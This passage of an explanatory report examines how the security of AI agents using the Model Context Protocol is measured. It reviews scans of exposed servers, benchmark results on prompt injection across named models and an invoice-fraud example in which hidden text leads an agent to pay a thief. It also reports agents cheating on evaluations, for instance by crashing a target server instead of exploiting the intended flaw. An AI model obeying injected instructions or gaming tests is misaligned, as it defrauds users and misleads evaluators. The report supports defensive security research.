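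CAISI's average of 57% has the same weakness, because it covers goals that range from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each goal separately. For its invoice agent, a firm could report drafts, released payments and changes to supplier records separately.

Attackers also adapt to the system they want to break into, so testing with a fixed list of attacks can understate the risk. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for one model, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. Tailored attacks are more realistic, but they make comparison harder because the two firms no longer face the same ones. The tester can instead hold effort constant, for example by giving the same team five days and 1,000 attempts against each deployment. Even then, the team may know more about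 one firm's model. Publishing results from both the fixed list and the equal-effort test seems the best compromise, since a firm that does well only on the fixed list has probably prepared for known attacks.

Some of that preparation may be aimed at the test itself. If the test invoices always include the sentence "our bank details have changed", a firm can score 0% by blocking that sentence, even though a fraudster could get past the block by writing "please use our new account". The firm could also tell its agent to refuse anything unusual during the week of the test. Measuring useful work would reveal this only if the test included enough unusual but honest invoices.

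A low attack success rate on an old test doesn't prove that anyone cheated. In *The Devil is in the Context*, none of the older attacks worked on any set-up, which the paper attributes to its use of a recent model. Whatever the reason, those attacks could no longer separate good defences from bad ones. With new test cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time when there was no defence.

Agents can find shortcuts in tests without any help from the firm. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes agents that looked up answers online or exploited gaps in the scoring. In at least 4.8% of the records from one set of cybersecurity tasks, an agent succeeded this way, for example by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. These tests measured ability, but security tests can have similar gaps. If the scoring software checks for payments to only one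 false account, the agent could pay a different false account and still pass.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the records of each test and agreeing in advance on what agents may use. When testing deployments, the tester should also keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly. Firms would then have to trust a result they can't fully reproduce, which is hard to accept if the tester also sells security products.

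## What have measurements of live deployments found?

A shared protocol makes one kind of comparison possible. Anyone can send the same opening message to thousands of systems, and those running an MCP server will usually reply in a recognisable form. These replies are probably the best evidence for the claim that standards let organisations benchmark their security, and researchers have collected many of them since 2025.

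### How a scan works

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest scans. The researchers first searched Shodan and FOFA, which index internet-connected machines, for text typical of MCP, such as "tools/list". They then removed entries with the same address and port, which left 28,715 candidates.

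Their program then sent each candidate the MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that returned a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (41%) offered their tools to anyone, 2,312 (29%) relied on a fixed password or API key, and 2,428 (30%) used OAuth. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which would have given any caller more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

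The researchers also tested 119 of the OAuth servers for login flaws and found at least one in every server. The most common flaw, found in 114, allowed an unknown program to register itself with any return address. An attacker could register their own address and send Maria a link to the genuine login page. If she logged in and approved the request, the server would send the attacker a code that can be exchanged for a token.

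The result for those 119 servers doesn't mean that every OAuth server is flawed. The researchers started with the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration. They dropped 387 as duplicates, 316 because strict company access controls kept testers out, and others that failed or didn't qualify. Those 316 may well be among the better protected servers.

### From 9% to 100% without a login

Other studies report very different shares of open servers. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) ran four scans in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. The paper's headline figure, 91.8%, is the share of tested servers that lacked OAuth. Lacking OAuth does not make a server open, because it may be protected by an API key instead. Padilla also tested only servers that could be reached without a login, so OAuth was bound to be rare among them. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers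 (23%) let callers use their tools without any credential.

The same distinction changes the result of the larger scan. Of the servers Zhou and colleagues counted, 41% had no login of any kind, while 70% had no OAuth.

The choice of list also affects the results. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) tried 179 addresses from two registries, which are catalogues where developers list their servers. Only 76 responded. Of these, 63 required a login, seven listed their tools without one, and six failed to connect properly. Smithery, a commercial platform, puts its own login in front of the servers it hosts, and 53 of its 56 servers required one, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many Smithery servers are in the sample.

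The newest of these studies, *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), randomly sampled 1,000 entries from the official MCP registry. On 24 October, 626 answered a greeting without a login and 292 required one. An entry that answers a greeting may not offer tools, however. Of the 127 entries that supported the July revision, 95 also returned a list of tools.

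Goldberg, of the security company Knostic, describes an early search that found 1,862 servers. His team checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to anyone who asked.

| Study | Source of the servers | Number in the count | What counted as open | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohail | Two registries | 76 | Listing tools without a login | 9% |
| Padilla | Eleven sources, including registries and search engines | 464 | Letting callers use tools without a credential | 23% |
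| Zhou and colleagues | Two search engines | 7,973 | Offering tools without a login | 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | The official registry | 1,000 | Answering a greeting without a login | 63% |
| Goldberg | One search engine | 119 | Listing tools without a login | 100% |

All five studies examined servers that use MCP, so the researchers could query them in the same way. They still had to choose which servers to query and what to count as open. The figures in this table differ so much that almost any company could look good or bad, depending on which figure a finance director took as the industry average.

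### Looking for flaws in the code

Many developers publish their servers' code, so researchers can also look for flaws without contacting a live system. In an early example, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source servers. They found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and tool poisoning, meaning instructions hidden in a tool's description to manipulate the model, in 5.5%.

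In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) tried to cover the whole official registry as it stood in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, and code was available for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched that code for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, such as a setting that turns authentication off.

Kraishan then checked a sample of the warnings by hand, which makes this study more useful than a plain count. Of 42 warnings about servers open to the network without authentication, 30 were right. The scanner had flagged 9.57% of servers for this, so the corrected share is:

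9.57% × 30 ÷ 42 ≈ 6.8%

Only seven of 42 warnings were right for command injection, where an attacker gets a server to run commands of their choosing. Excluding the false warnings lowered the share affected from 1.06% to 0.18%. The share with any serious weakness fell from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

These corrections remove false alarms but don't add the flaws that the scanner missed. Kraishan checked 120 of the roughly 244,000 files without warnings and found real problems in two. If the 120 were typical, about 4,000 of the files without warnings would contain a missed problem, which is more than the number of genuine warnings. That estimate is very rough because it rests on only two cases, but the true share of flawed servers could be well above 7.6%.

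The 7.6% is close to the 7.2% in the 2025 study, but this is probably a coincidence, because the two studies used different tools to look for different things. The 2025 study found tool poisoning, while Kraishan found no cases. Kraishan's scanner could recognise only fairly obvious hidden instructions, and Kraishan warns that published figures may differ as much because of the detectors as because of the servers.

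*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,121 servers with a more elaborate detector than Kraishan's, using a language model and conventional code analysis. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, about eight times as many per server as Kraishan's scanner. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of the reports on isolated copies and succeeded with 124.

Nearly a third of the reports involved combinations of tools. For example, a server might have one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks those that delete files. An attacker can use the first to write a script that deletes files and the second to run it. Checking each tool separately would miss this.

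Published code also doesn't show how a company runs it. A company may put a server that accepts connections from anywhere behind a firewall, or run a carefully written server with its login switched off.

### What changes between scans

Several companies have published rising counts of exposed servers. TrendAI found 492 in July 2025 and 1,467 a few months later. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Bitsight, another security company, had found roughly 1,000. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 for 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 for 6 May. Censys had started collecting data only four days before its first count, so much of the increase probably came from its scanner finding servers that were already online.

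Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, used 120 snapshots of the official registry and found that it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 between 30 April and 28 July 2026. This growth doesn't show whether the typical server became more or less secure.

Following the same servers is a better way to measure change over time, as Wang and colleagues did when they contacted their 1,000 entries again on 24 November. The number requiring a login had fallen from 292 to 275, but the individual results don't suggest that access had loosened. Eight entries that had been open in October now required a login, while six had gone the other way. Most of the others that no longer required a login had stopped responding or gave an unclear answer.

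The number of unreachable entries rose from 40 to 119, and a fault at a single host caused 47 of the November failures. In Padilla's scans, 193 of 464 servers disappeared within three days. Some may have been temporary test servers, so their disappearance doesn't mean anyone fixed them.

Changes to the protocol can also disrupt a series of measurements. The July revision removed the greeting that earlier scans relied on, so Wang and colleagues had to send both the old greeting and its replacement. In October, 29 entries responded only to the replacement, and a scanner built a year earlier would have missed them. In November, 73% of the entries that responded without a login showed support only for older versions. One month is too short to establish a trend, and a third round is planned for late December.

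### Copies, abandoned projects and decoys

These studies usually count addresses or registry entries, not companies. Suppose a scan finds 1,000 servers. One provider runs 400 identical copies that require no login, and 600 other organisations run one server each, 60 of which require no login. Then 46% of the servers require no login, but only about 10% of the organisations run such a server.

Services that are counted separately may not be independent of each other. Censys found that 43% of services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other, and that a single address hosted 177 services. The 1,000 entries in the study by Wang and colleagues came from only 685 groups of related web addresses. Allowing for this grouping widened the margin around the study's 73% figure from 69–76% to 59–82%.

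Catalogues also contain many invalid or outdated entries. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and found that fewer than half were valid projects. Of the valid servers, 22% had not been updated for more than a year. A flaw in an abandoned project matters if companies still run it, but a count of projects can't show whether they do.

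Some servers are open on purpose. A weather service may not need a login, and most of the 411 financial trading services that Censys counted only supplied data such as share prices. But about 90 services advertised tools with names like "run_command", and nine appeared to handle payments. Censys didn't try to use any of these tools, so it couldn't tell whether they worked. One server that seemed to publish a company's production passwords was probably a decoy for catching attackers.

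### The servers that outsiders can't inspect

The payment system that the accounts agent uses would probably not appear in any of these scans, because a sensible company keeps it on a private network. Many other MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent and have no internet address. Padilla suspects that these local servers may be the majority. The studies describe what people have left visible or published, which could be more or less secure than what companies run internally.

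Even when a server is on the public internet, a login requirement keeps outside testers from learning most of what they would want to know. Sohail reached 76 servers but could check for hidden instructions in the tools of only the seven that required no login. All seven passed, but this doesn't show whether the other 69 were safe. Because outsiders can measure less about a well-protected server, a public ranking would have the most detail on the companies with the weakest protection.

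Scans also cover servers, not agents, so they can't show which model a company uses, what instructions the model has, or whether a clerk checks the payments it makes.

### Where the 11% came from

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, June 2026) appears to fill this gap, because it rated the agents themselves. Its findings are rather different from the account in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), which reported the result as though 89 of 100 agents had failed a test.

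The researchers chose 100 agent products from ten classes, such as coding agents and browser agents, for their importance in the market. It wasn't a random sample, so the results can't be projected onto all agents. They scored how easily an attacker could compromise each product, how much damage could follow, and how good its defences were. They then used the first and last of these scores to sort the products into four groups:

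| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| Many ways to attack | 11% | 40% |
| Few ways to attack | 33% | 16% |

The 11% are products that are both highly capable and well defended. Another 33% are well defended but less capable, so 44% have strong defences by the study's measure. An invoice agent that can only draft payments might fall outside the 11% because its makers sensibly limited what it can do.

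Only 17% of the credits the researchers gave for defences rested on public evidence, such as published research, code that others can inspect or compliance documents. This evidence isn't the same as an independent test. The 44% figure could therefore be too high if vendors exaggerated, although a defence without public evidence may still work.

Neelou and colleagues also found that the same product could score very differently as shipped by its vendor than as set up by a customer. The difference was sometimes larger than the difference between whole classes of agent. They recommend scoring both versions. The 100 agents were products that companies can buy, so the study doesn't show how safely any particular company runs them.

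### What a company can use

The method is the most useful part of this research for a company. Its security team can send both kinds of greeting to the company's own addresses from outside the network, without credentials, and see which ones respond. If the payment system lists its tools, that needs fixing whatever the industry average is. For servers that use OAuth, the team can also try registering an unknown program with a return address outside the company, which worked on 114 of the 119 servers tested.

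Companies need to repeat the checks, since Bharti found that about 12% of registry entries changed in some way within 30 days. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had kept their name but moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but MCP gives customers no warning of them. A company should therefore record the host and tools of each outside server it uses and look into any change.

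Comparing percentages is less helpful because the share of open servers, like an attack success rate, doesn't show how much is at stake. A company with one open server that can draft payments has a more urgent problem than a company with ten that only publish delivery times.

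## Can an agent follow the standard and still be insecure?

The accounts agent opens the chair supplier's invoice and reads the line in white type that gives a new bank account. The invoice matches the order, so the agent drafts a €6,000 payment to that account. Its message follows the July 2026 revision of MCP, its token permits a draft of that size, and the log records every step. Maria sees a familiar supplier and the amount she expected, so she releases the money, which goes to a thief's account.

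Nothing here broke the standard. The fault was in the model, which wrongly treated a line that no clerk could see as true. But the company could have lost the same €6,000 through a fault somewhere else, which a different party would have to fix.

| Where the fault lies | How the payment could go wrong | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol | Two servers offer payment tools with the same name, and no rule settles which one the agent should call | The protocol's maintainers |
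| The software that implements it | A server lets one caller continue another caller's session | The software's developers, and then each company by updating |
| The local settings | An administrator lets the agent release payments by itself | The company |
| The model's judgement | The agent believes a line hidden in an invoice | The model's developer in part; the company can limit the damage |

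Official software can have security flaws. Most developers build on a development kit, ready-made code for handling the protocol's messages. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists seven flaws from 2025 and 2026 in the official MCP kit for Python. In affected versions, one flaw let anyone who knew the identifier of an open session send messages in it, whatever token they presented. Another could make a client send its API key to a different website.

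One of the 2025 entries is harder to classify because the kit left a protection for locally run servers off by default. That could be a fault in the kit or in the developer's settings, but a developer who never opens the settings goes without the protection either way.

Suppliers also limit which faults they will take responsibility for. HashiCorp offers an MCP server for Vault, its product for storing passwords and keys. Its *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model. This is reasonable, since HashiCorp can't repair another firm's model. But if every supplier does the same, the company that put the parts together has to deal with the hidden line in the invoice, and it probably can't repair the model either.

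### Twelve weaknesses in four protocols

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in the designs of MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. They collected threats from earlier research and identified twelve weaknesses, four for each stage of an agent's or tool's life. These include weak identity checks during set-up, credentials that permit too much during operation, and old credentials that still work after an update.

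For each protocol, they rated how likely an attacker was to exploit each weakness and how much harm would follow, both from 1 to 3. They multiplied the two ratings and called a product of 1 or 2 low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. For example, a weakness that is moderately likely to be exploited and would cause severe harm scores 2 × 3 = 6, which is high. An unlikely disaster (1 × 3) and a frequent nuisance (3 × 1) both count as medium, although a company whose agent can pay out €50,000 at a time is unlikely to treat them alike.

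The researchers based the ratings on the specifications and their own judgement rather than on records of attacks, because the protocols were too new to have many.

| Protocol | Set-up | Operation | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Exposed: tools can register without strict identity checks | High risk: nothing ties a tool to its provider | High risk: no forced cancellation of old credentials |
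| A2A | In the middle: sign-in limits misuse, but names need not be unique | Moderate risk | Sign-in limits the spread of damage, but old versions can return |
| Agora | Exposed: agents declare their own identities | High risk: attackers can alter the documents that define message formats | High risk: outdated or false documents can spread |
| Agent Network Protocol | Low to medium risk: identifiers are unique and agents can verify them | Mixed: strong identity checks, but damage can spread between layers | Lower than the others, though partners update at different times |

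None of the four protocols was rated low-risk for every weakness, even during set-up alone. Their ranking is less certain. A2A owes much of its better rating to OAuth, but a server that uses a fixed API key instead can still conform to the standard. The researchers also treated A2A's agent cards as unsigned, although version 1.0 lets firms sign them. Anbiaee and colleagues note that there are few published security analyses of the Agent Network Protocol, so its faults are less likely to have been found.

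### Two payment tools with the same name

The researchers tested only one of the twelve weaknesses, and only in MCP. They connected a client to two servers, one run by an approved payment provider and the other by an attacker. Both servers offered a payment authorisation tool with the same name. The attacker couldn't break into the client's machine or intercept its traffic, but the attack only required the malicious server to be on the client's list. It would also work if a previously harmless server added a new tool.

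| How the client chose between the tools | Who had the advantage | Calls that went to the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The first server on the list | Approved provider | 0 |
| The first server on the list | Attacker | 100 |
| The description that best matched the task | Approved provider | 0 |
| The description that best matched the task | Attacker | 100 |
| At random, between identical descriptions | Neither | 52 |

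These percentages tell us less than they seem to. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so the other 99 runs added almost nothing to the first, and a coin toss might also produce 52 out of 100. The experiment also used a simple scoring rule in place of the language model. But it does provide the single case needed to show that a client can send a payment request to the wrong firm without breaking any rule of MCP.

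Anbiaee and colleagues propose that providers sign their tools, so that a client can check who offers each one. Even without signatures, a careful company could have its client refuse to load two tools with the same name, or always put the server's name in front of the tool's. But another company could do neither and still follow the standard.

### Nine models in the same agent

Testing the model's judgement requires a different kind of experiment. AgentDojo predates MCP, but researchers built tests for MCP in 2025. These include MCPTox, which focused on harmful tool descriptions, and MCPSecBench, which tested attacks on finished products such as Cursor and Claude Desktop. Each product has its own instructions and guardrails, so one product's results may not apply to another that uses the same model.

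Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, therefore changed only the agent's model. They prepared 25 types of attack in five versions each, set in fields such as finance, healthcare and insurance. The agent could use 75 tools on 16 MCP servers. Each of nine models faced each version three times, for 375 trials per model and 3,375 in all.

On average, 64.4% of the attacks succeeded. The table shows the overall rate for each model and the rates for two kinds of attack that had quite different results.

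| Model | All 25 types of attack | Instructions planted in a file | Attacks on the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.3% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 61.1% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 64.5% | 33.3% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5% | 100% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 68.0% | 100% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 74.1% | 93.3% | 75.6% |
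| Grok 4.3 | 81.6% | 100% | 80.0% |

The middle column is the closest match to the white line in the invoice. Suppose the finance director is choosing between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 for the accounts agent. GPT-5.5 has the better overall rate, 67.5% against 73.1%. But planted instructions succeeded every time against GPT-5.5 and never against GPT-4.1, so if she chose by the overall rate, she would pick the wrong model for this job. Each figure in that column comes from only 15 trials of five scenarios, so she should repeat the test with her own invoices before relying on the result.

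Two types of attack succeeded in every trial against every model. One redirected the connection to a different server, with no sign of this in the model's input. The other exploited faulty client software. Changing the model can't fix either problem. Without these two types, the overall attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.7 would fall from 44.3% to about 39.5%.

Look-alike servers and tools are a less clear-cut case. Servers that impersonated genuine ones succeeded in 94.8% of trials, which suggests that the confusion in the two-server experiment isn't confined to simple scoring rules. For look-alike tools, the rate was exactly 60% for eight of the nine models. The attack had five versions, so probably three nearly always worked and two nearly always failed. In that case the figure depends more on the scenarios than on the models.

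### What COPEX leaves out

Attacks succeeded less often overall against the small versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, which ran on the researchers' own workstation, than against GPT-5.5. This may not reflect better judgement. One type of attack, which tries to get the agent to make an unnecessary extra tool call, worked on GPT-5.5 in 80% of trials but never on the two small models. The small models may have recognised the attack, or they may have been unable to follow the instructions well enough to be misled.

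A measure of task completion would help separate these explanations, but COPEX doesn't include one. Birhan and colleagues argue that task completion depends on the whole agent, and that an agent can obey an attacker and still finish the user's task. Both points are true and are good reasons not to rely on task completion alone, but it is still needed as a second measure.

The same gap affects the results for defences. The researchers added a second model that scanned the user's request before the agent started, then scanned the tool descriptions and results before the agent's model read them. Across eight types of attack and four models, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 80.6% to 41.2%. But if the scanner blocked the user's request, the trial ended and counted as a failed attack. In a real accounts department, that would leave Maria's invoice unpaid. The 41.2% figure doesn't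 measure how many honest invoices the scanner would also have stopped.

These defence tests used only five trials for each combination of model, attack and defence. One attack, which altered the details that the agent sent to a tool, succeeded once in five trials against an undefended GPT-5.5 and three times in five with both scanners on. The scanners probably didn't make the attack more effective, because with so few trials, one or two chance results can shift the success rate by 20 or 40 percentage points.

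### Do model rankings hold?

The ranking of models in COPEX is only partly stable across types of attack. The two Claude models had the lowest rates for attacks that entered through the user's task and its files, through the client, and through servers and tools. For attacks on the connection, the small Qwen model had the lowest rate and Claude Opus 4.7 was fifth. GPT-5 Mini was the weakest of the nine models against attacks through the task and its files, but tied for second against attacks on the connection.

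The scoring method can also change how models rank. The researchers scored four models on the same six attacks in two ways. When fixed rules checked for particular events, attacks succeeded in 80.0% of trials on Grok 4.3 and 83.3% on Gemini 3.1, so Grok looked slightly safer. That order reversed when a language model judged the results, with rates of 93.3% for Grok and 86.7% for Gemini. Each model had only 30 trials under each method, so the first gap was one trial and the second was two. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 ranked first and second under both methods.

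Comparing one benchmark with another is harder still. *MCPShield* (2026) tests a defence against 76 malicious MCP servers from six collections of attacks, including MCPSecBench. None of its six models appears in COPEX, so readers can't use one ranking to check the other.

Both benchmarks use MCP and report an attack success rate, but even with the same models, the rates would measure different things. *MCPShield* counts the share of malicious servers that can cause harm, while COPEX counts the share of trials in which an attack succeeds. If ten malicious servers each get three attempts and each succeeds once, the rate is 33% of trials, but 100% of servers if one success is enough to count a server as harmful.

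### Does MCP make attacks easier?

A company deciding whether to adopt MCP might care more about how it compares with the connectors the company already has. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 7 to 15 percentage points more often when the same scenarios ran through MCP. For AgentDojo, it compares an original attack success rate of less than 25% for the best agent with 38.7% through MCP.

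*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger gap, measured with a benchmark called MCPBench. Across 847 scenarios with three models from 2024, attacks succeeded an average of 26.4% of the time without MCP and 53.7% with it. The difference was greatest for attacks that spread from one server to another, which succeeded 19.7% of the time without MCP and 61.3% with it.

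A likely reason for the last result is that MCP makes it easy to give one model descriptions and replies from many servers. An instruction hidden in a delivery notice can then influence a call to the payment system. A company using custom connectors may have linked the agent to fewer systems. Some of the extra risk would then come from the extra connections, which are also the reason for adopting MCP.

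The size of the effect remains uncertain. Rises of 7 to 15 points and of 27 points can't both be the general effect of using MCP, and the second source limits its figures to the agents, tools and MCP configurations tested. The comparison also depends on how well built the non-MCP connectors are. A company whose own connectors share one permanent password might well become safer by switching to MCP.

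### The OX Security disclosure

If thousands of companies use the same protocol and development kits, they may also share the same flaws. In April 2026, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, from the software security vendor OX Security, described one example, a weakness in the way MCP starts servers that run on the agent's own machine.

The client starts such a server by running a command from its configuration. This is harmless if only a trusted administrator can change the configuration. OX found products in which outsiders could influence the configuration and so decide what the machine ran. They could then read stored keys, databases and chat records. According to OX, the official kits for every supported language, including Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, used this design.

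OX ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten products with serious flaws, three of which had a fix at the time. It also submitted a harmless test entry to eleven MCP catalogues, and nine accepted it. Its largest figures, more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, need more care because the number of downloads is not the number of servers, and a server is open to this attack only if untrusted input can reach its configuration.

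By OX's account, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. Anthropic held that this way of starting local servers was a secure default and that developers were responsible for cleaning the input. OX had asked that the official kits run only commands that were on an approved list or declared in advance.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a client that starts a server on its own machine has already allowed that server to run code there, so a malicious server gains nothing new by attacking the client. The policy adds that this kind of connection "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't confine what the server can do.

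That reasoning is sound when a user chooses to run a bad server, but it's less convincing for the cases OX found, where an outsider could make that choice for the user. The immediate fault in those cases lay with the products that let an outsider's text reach the command, and Anthropic was right that their developers could have prevented it. But when many teams make the same mistake with the same kit, a safer default would probably have helped, although developers who write their own local servers would have had the extra work of approving each command.

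The MCP project's guidance now requires a client that offers one-click installation of a local server to show the user the exact command and ask for approval. It only recommends running the server in a confined environment. An approval prompt can protect a user at their own computer, but it is of little use on a web service where nobody is watching the screen.

### Repairing a shared design

The usual reply to the objection is that specialists can review a shared design together and repair it once. Some evidence supports this. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) reviewed MCP's security and worked with Anthropic and the protocol's maintainers on its recommendations. When somebody reports a flaw in one official kit, the maintainers check the others for it so that they can publish the fixes together, which nobody does for 360 custom connectors.

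The July revision of MCP repairs the design by marking automatic registration for removal. That feature was behind the most common login flaw that Zhou and colleagues found, and the change steers every developer away from it at once.

Companies still have to adopt fixes to the standard's text. Kale (2026) writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the four main development kits supported the July revision by the end of its first day. But almost four months later, most of the registry entries that Wang and colleagues could check without a login still showed support only for older versions.

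A change to a shared standard can also expose everyone who uses it to a new risk. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports Akamai's warning that attackers could get past a gateway's controls if the header added in the July revision didn't match the message. The payment server therefore has to check that the two match, or the gateway may approve one action while the server carries out another.

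A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose 100 companies write their own connectors, and each has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. On average, ten companies are exposed, and it's practically impossible that all 100 are. Now suppose they all use one shared design, and better review has cut the chance of a serious flaw to 2%. On average, only two companies are exposed, but there is a 98% chance that none are and a 2% chance that all 100 are. A single company should prefer the shared design. An insurer that covers all 100, or a government that worries about payments stopping everywhere on the same day, might reasonably prefer separate connectors, even though more companies would be exposed on average.

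The reply is right when the fault lies in the shared design or kit, its maintainers agree that it is a fault, and companies install the fix promptly. In the OX case, the maintainers did not agree. Because they controlled the shared design, they could have protected everyone at once, and their refusal left each product's developers to fix the problem separately. The objection is strongest in such disputes, and in the months between the release of a fix and its installation.

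Many flaws are in individual products that use the standard, so they fall outside this argument. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported in late November that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP and had bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Developers had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed.

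## Have audits, certificates and public grades made security comparable?

A finance director choosing between two invoice agents probably can't test their security by attacking them herself. She would rather look up a grade, as she can for a website's encryption. Web encryption, payment cards and financial data sharing each have a shared security standard and many years of test results. These three cases show when an outsider can use such results to compare two organisations' security.

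### Letter grades for encrypted websites

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which many people still call by its predecessor's name, SSL, is the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. A site's operator decides which versions of the protocol to accept and how strong the encryption keys should be, so one site that uses TLS can protect its visitors better than another.

SSL Labs, a free testing service, grades these choices. Its software connects to a site from outside, tries various versions and settings, and turns the server's replies into a letter grade. Anyone can repeat the test without the owner's cooperation. SSL Labs' *SSL Pulse* summarises the results for about 150,000 popular sites and counts a site as secure only if it has an A and is safe from two particular attacks. SSLInsights' *30+ Latest SSL/TLS Certificates Statistics 2026* reports that 28.7% of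 the 134,380 sites surveyed in June 2025 had inadequate security.

Changes over time are easiest to see in individual settings. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, became a standard in 2018, and SSLInsights reports that 75.3% of the sites in SSL Pulse supported it by June 2025. Grades are harder to follow over several years because graders keep raising their requirements, so a program's grade can fall even when the program hasn't changed. How's My SSL?, which grades browsers and other client software, published a timetable for such changes in *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026). It would rate TLS 1.3 connections without protection against future quantum computers "Improvable" from June 2026 and "Bad" from 14 December.

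Graders also disagree. How's My SSL? will mark every TLS 1.2 connection as "Bad" from the same December date, while SSL Pulse still recommends TLS 1.2 as the minimum. Researchers may also have to change how they measure, even when they keep the same list of sites. Helme (2026) largely rebuilt his software to detect the new protection before scanning 819,002 sites for *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, so several of his figures have no earlier values.

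Websites face no automatic penalty for a poor encryption grade, but they do for some of the faults that lower it. Browsers warn visitors when a site's certificate is faulty, and Google ranks encrypted sites higher in its search results. These warnings and rankings may have improved web encryption at least as much as the grades did.

Like the browser padlock, an A grade covers only the connection, not how a shop stores card numbers. Kopriva (2024), in *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024*, treats support for old versions of SSL and TLS as an informal indicator of security across the internet as a whole. That seems reasonable for the internet, but checking for old versions would be a poor way to choose between two shops.

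### Twelve requirements for payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers how businesses handle card numbers. Its twelve requirements include network protection, encryption, staff access and security policies. Large merchants generally hire an outside assessor every year, while many smaller ones fill in a questionnaire. The card networks enforce the standard through the banks that process merchants' payments, and those banks can pass fines on to merchants.

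Verizon, a telecommunications company that also advises on payment security, has published compliance rates in that field for many years. In a survey from about 2015, 80% of organisations failed an interim assessment (Digital Transactions). Full compliance reached 55.4% in 2016 but fell to 52.5% in the next report (Information Security Buzz, *Payment Security Compliance Drops For The First Time In Six Years*, 2018). By 2019 it was 27.9% (Security Management, *Payment Problems*).

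The fall from 55.4% to 27.9% looks like a collapse, but a company that misses one requirement out of twelve isn't fully compliant. If companies met each requirement independently of the others, the share meeting all twelve would be:

- 0.95¹² ≈ 54%, if 95% of companies met each requirement
- 0.90¹² ≈ 28%, if 90% did

A drop of five percentage points on each requirement could therefore halve the headline rate. Real failures aren't independent, since a careless company tends to miss several requirements, but the calculation shows that a single pass rate is a poor measure of the size of the problem. The requirements have changed too. Verizon counts 11 updates to the standard, and companies had until 31 March 2025 to comply with version 4.0.

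An assessment also covers only one moment and a sample of systems. In the report covered by Digital Transactions, Verizon wrote that passing proves only that a company could demonstrate compliance at that time, for the sites, devices and systems the assessor had selected. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began copying some 40 million card numbers from its tills.

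Target's breach shows that a compliant company can lose card data, but not that compliance is useless. Finding that most breached companies were non-compliant would also be weak evidence that the standard works. If 28% of companies were compliant and compliance offered no protection, about 72% of breached companies would still be non-compliant, the same share as among all companies. Investigators also examine a breached company far more thoroughly than an annual assessor does, so they are more likely to find a lapse.

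Testing whether compliance reduces breaches would require comparing the breach rates of similar compliant and non-compliant companies. Compliance rates alone don't provide that comparison. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* still treats how organisations should "measure security control effectiveness" as a fundamental question, about twenty years after the first version of the payment card standard.

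### A test that banks have to pass

In open banking, a customer lets another company's app read an account or start a payment. Banks and apps do this through OAuth, which MCP's optional authorisation procedure also uses. OAuth leaves developers many choices, so the OpenID Foundation wrote stricter rules for financial services, called FAPI.

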